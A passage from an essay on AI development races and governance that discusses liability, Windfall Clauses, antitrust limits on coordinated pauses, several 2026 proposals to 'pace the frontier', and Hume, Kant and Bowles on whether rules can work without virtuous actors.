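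A more basic limit on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $300 billion does $3 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth, and its owners can ignore the rest. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory would go as slowly as the common rule requires if it counted the public's loss as 32 times its own. The people running it could weigh the loss that heavily out of conscience, but a court could not make them do so, because the catastrophe would already have cost the company everything. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents, unless the law also makes companies pay for taking risks before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring them to buy insurance.

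### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a Windfall Clause, AI developers promise to give away much of any extraordinarily large profits they eventually make. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because it probably won't win the AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the 2021 paper that restated Armstrong's model for companies, found that firms would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and would join more often when the race was more dangerous.

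Who gets the money matters a great deal. Suppose two companies in Armstrong's model know nothing about anyone's capability, and μ = 1. Each values winning at 1 and losing or a disaster at 0, so enmity is 1 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the winner must give the loser a share *f* of its gains, winning is worth 1 − *f* and losing is worth *f*, so enmity falls to (1 − 2*f*)/(1 − *f*). Giving the loser a quarter lowers the risk to 25 percent, and giving it a third lowers the risk to 0.

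Now suppose the winner gives the same share to charity, and neither company cares about charity. The winner gains less from winning but also loses less in a disaster, so enmity stays at 1 and the risk stays at 50 percent. Donations make the companies more careful only if they care about the charities, or if they would also lose something besides the prize in a disaster, such as their existing business.

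OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains a more drastic promise. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping this promise would reduce enmity and the number of competitors. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and a company that won a windfall might be powerful enough to keep the money.

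### Fewer competitors, or fewer secrets?

Mergers would lower the risk in Gan's model but generally raise it in Polborn's, so the safety case for them is weak. Competition law also restricts mergers with good reason, because a company with fewer rivals can charge more and gains more power.

Companies could instead remain separate and agree to slow down, but competition law may forbid that too. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, suggests that federal agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Lawfare has also published an argument that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety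 measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

The companies have some reason to worry. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can recognise genuine safety measures. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Gan thinks the law could treat agreements about the speed of research differently from agreements about prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If the government set the pace instead, companies could slow down together without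 any agreement among themselves.

Gan also describes a remedy that needs no speed limit. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace the common rule would set. But the findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out, and anyone who wanted to misuse them. Persson and Savulescu's argument about dangerous weapons applies here, because the danger grows with the number of people who have access.

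Letting people download a finished model is different from publishing how to make it, but it raises a similar worry. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting such releases, and that Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

### Three proposals from 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab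 Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Tools for checking how fast a rival is moving would increase trust and reduce how long a company could cheat unnoticed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) said that the industry had to slow down now. He gave a structural explanation, that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse, but also made a claim about character, that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

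On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, not only when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
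- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei would leave companies liable in civil courts and let individual states demand more. The waiting period and the thresholds come closest to Gan's common rule, because they limit speed and apply to every frontier company. But the delay might total only about a year, if the period Gan models contained four generations of AI and each waited 90 days. In his model, even the best use of a year's delay left a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

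Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, so it is harder to explain as damage control than the summer's pauses.

The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. It is a voluntary agreement signed by President Trump and six technology companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names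 no common auditor or testing method.

Gan predicts the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory gains as much by hurrying as it did before. The audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety research, though his model suggests the companies would then race harder, which would undo part of the benefit. Companies don't have to publish the audit results, so their rivals may learn little about whether they are keeping their word. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it depends on the character of the people who signed it.

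*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for stopping development when a model proves dangerous, describes four ways to get companies to pause: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. The accord relies mostly on public pressure, while Amodei now wants a legal requirement. On the same day as his second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, observed in early December that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

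An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also learn from it later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, fear of China is a weaker reason to reject a national rule than it seems.

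### Whom would the rules protect?

Several critics think the main purpose of such rules is to protect the companies that ask for them. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. For example, an audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 20 percent if it earns $50 million.

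Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already impose some duties only on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that start-ups say such thresholds don't spare them the cost.

A waiting period takes time rather than money, so it should be easier on small companies than an audit. But if everyone waits equally long, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it.

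A rule can protect both incumbents and the public. In Gan's model, a law that kept a fourth laboratory out of the race would hold the risk at 75 percent instead of letting it rise to 81, and would also spare the other three laboratories a competitor. If a company would profit from a rule, that is a good reason to read the rule carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Congressman Greg Casar says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable".

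### Can rules do without virtue?

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest, so that the rules do not depend on people being good. He did not believe that everyone was a knave, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained that honour restrains individuals much better than groups, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval whatever outsiders think of him. Employees who serve their company may be able to count on their colleagues' approval in the same way.

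Immanuel Kant claimed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets their selfish aims against each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Three laboratories that all want a limit on how fast they develop AI, and all plan to break it, are in much the same position. On Kant's view, they need good inspectors more than they need better motives.

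The economist Samuel Bowles objects in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules made for knaves can crowd out good conduct. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), at ten day-care centres in Haifa. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. Four weeks into the study, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres, with no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness stayed at the higher level. A likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

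The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose an executive would gain 2 by cutting the tests, but would feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 2.5, so he runs them. A regulator then introduces a fine of 0.5. If he comes to see the fine as the price of skipping the tests and his guilt halves, his total loss from cutting them falls to 1.75, and he cuts them. A fine of 3 would stop him even if he felt no guilt. But if the regulator catches only one offender in six, he would pay 0.5 on average, the same as the smaller fine if it were always enforced.

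The Haifa experiment is therefore a better argument against weak fines than against fines in general. A fine may also remove less guilt at a company whose shareholders expect it to weigh every cost than it does in a parent. Bowles doesn't reject incentives. He discusses Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which was introduced with a publicity campaign in 2002 and cut their use by 94 percent within weeks. Shoppers seem to have taken the tax as a reminder of their duty to others. A law that makes skipping a safety test an offence may similarly weaken engineers' consciences less than one that charges a fee for it.

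Hume and Kant also have to explain who would pass the rules if everyone were selfish. Suppose a safety law would save each of 100 million voters $100, or $10 billion in total, and would cost the AI companies $1 billion. A selfish voter wouldn't give up an afternoon to campaign for it, because her effort would hardly affect its chances and she would get her $100 anyway if it passed. The companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it. In a country of selfish people, the law could easily fail even though it would save voters ten times what it would cost the companies.

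Selfish companies might ask for a law that freed them from the pressure to race, but they would ask for one that suited them and, like Gan's common rule, did not account for the public's losses.

Enforcement has the same problem. A selfish inspector would take a bribe, or go easy on a company that might later hire him. A second inspector could watch him, but someone would have to watch the second inspector too. Kant's devils could offer a large reward to anyone who exposed a corrupt official, but they would still need a court that paid it honestly. So rules depend on some virtue, though they may need much less of it than a plan to reform every chief executive would. A speed limit can work on greedy companies as long as enough legislators, inspectors and witnesses do their jobs even when they would gain more by not doing them.
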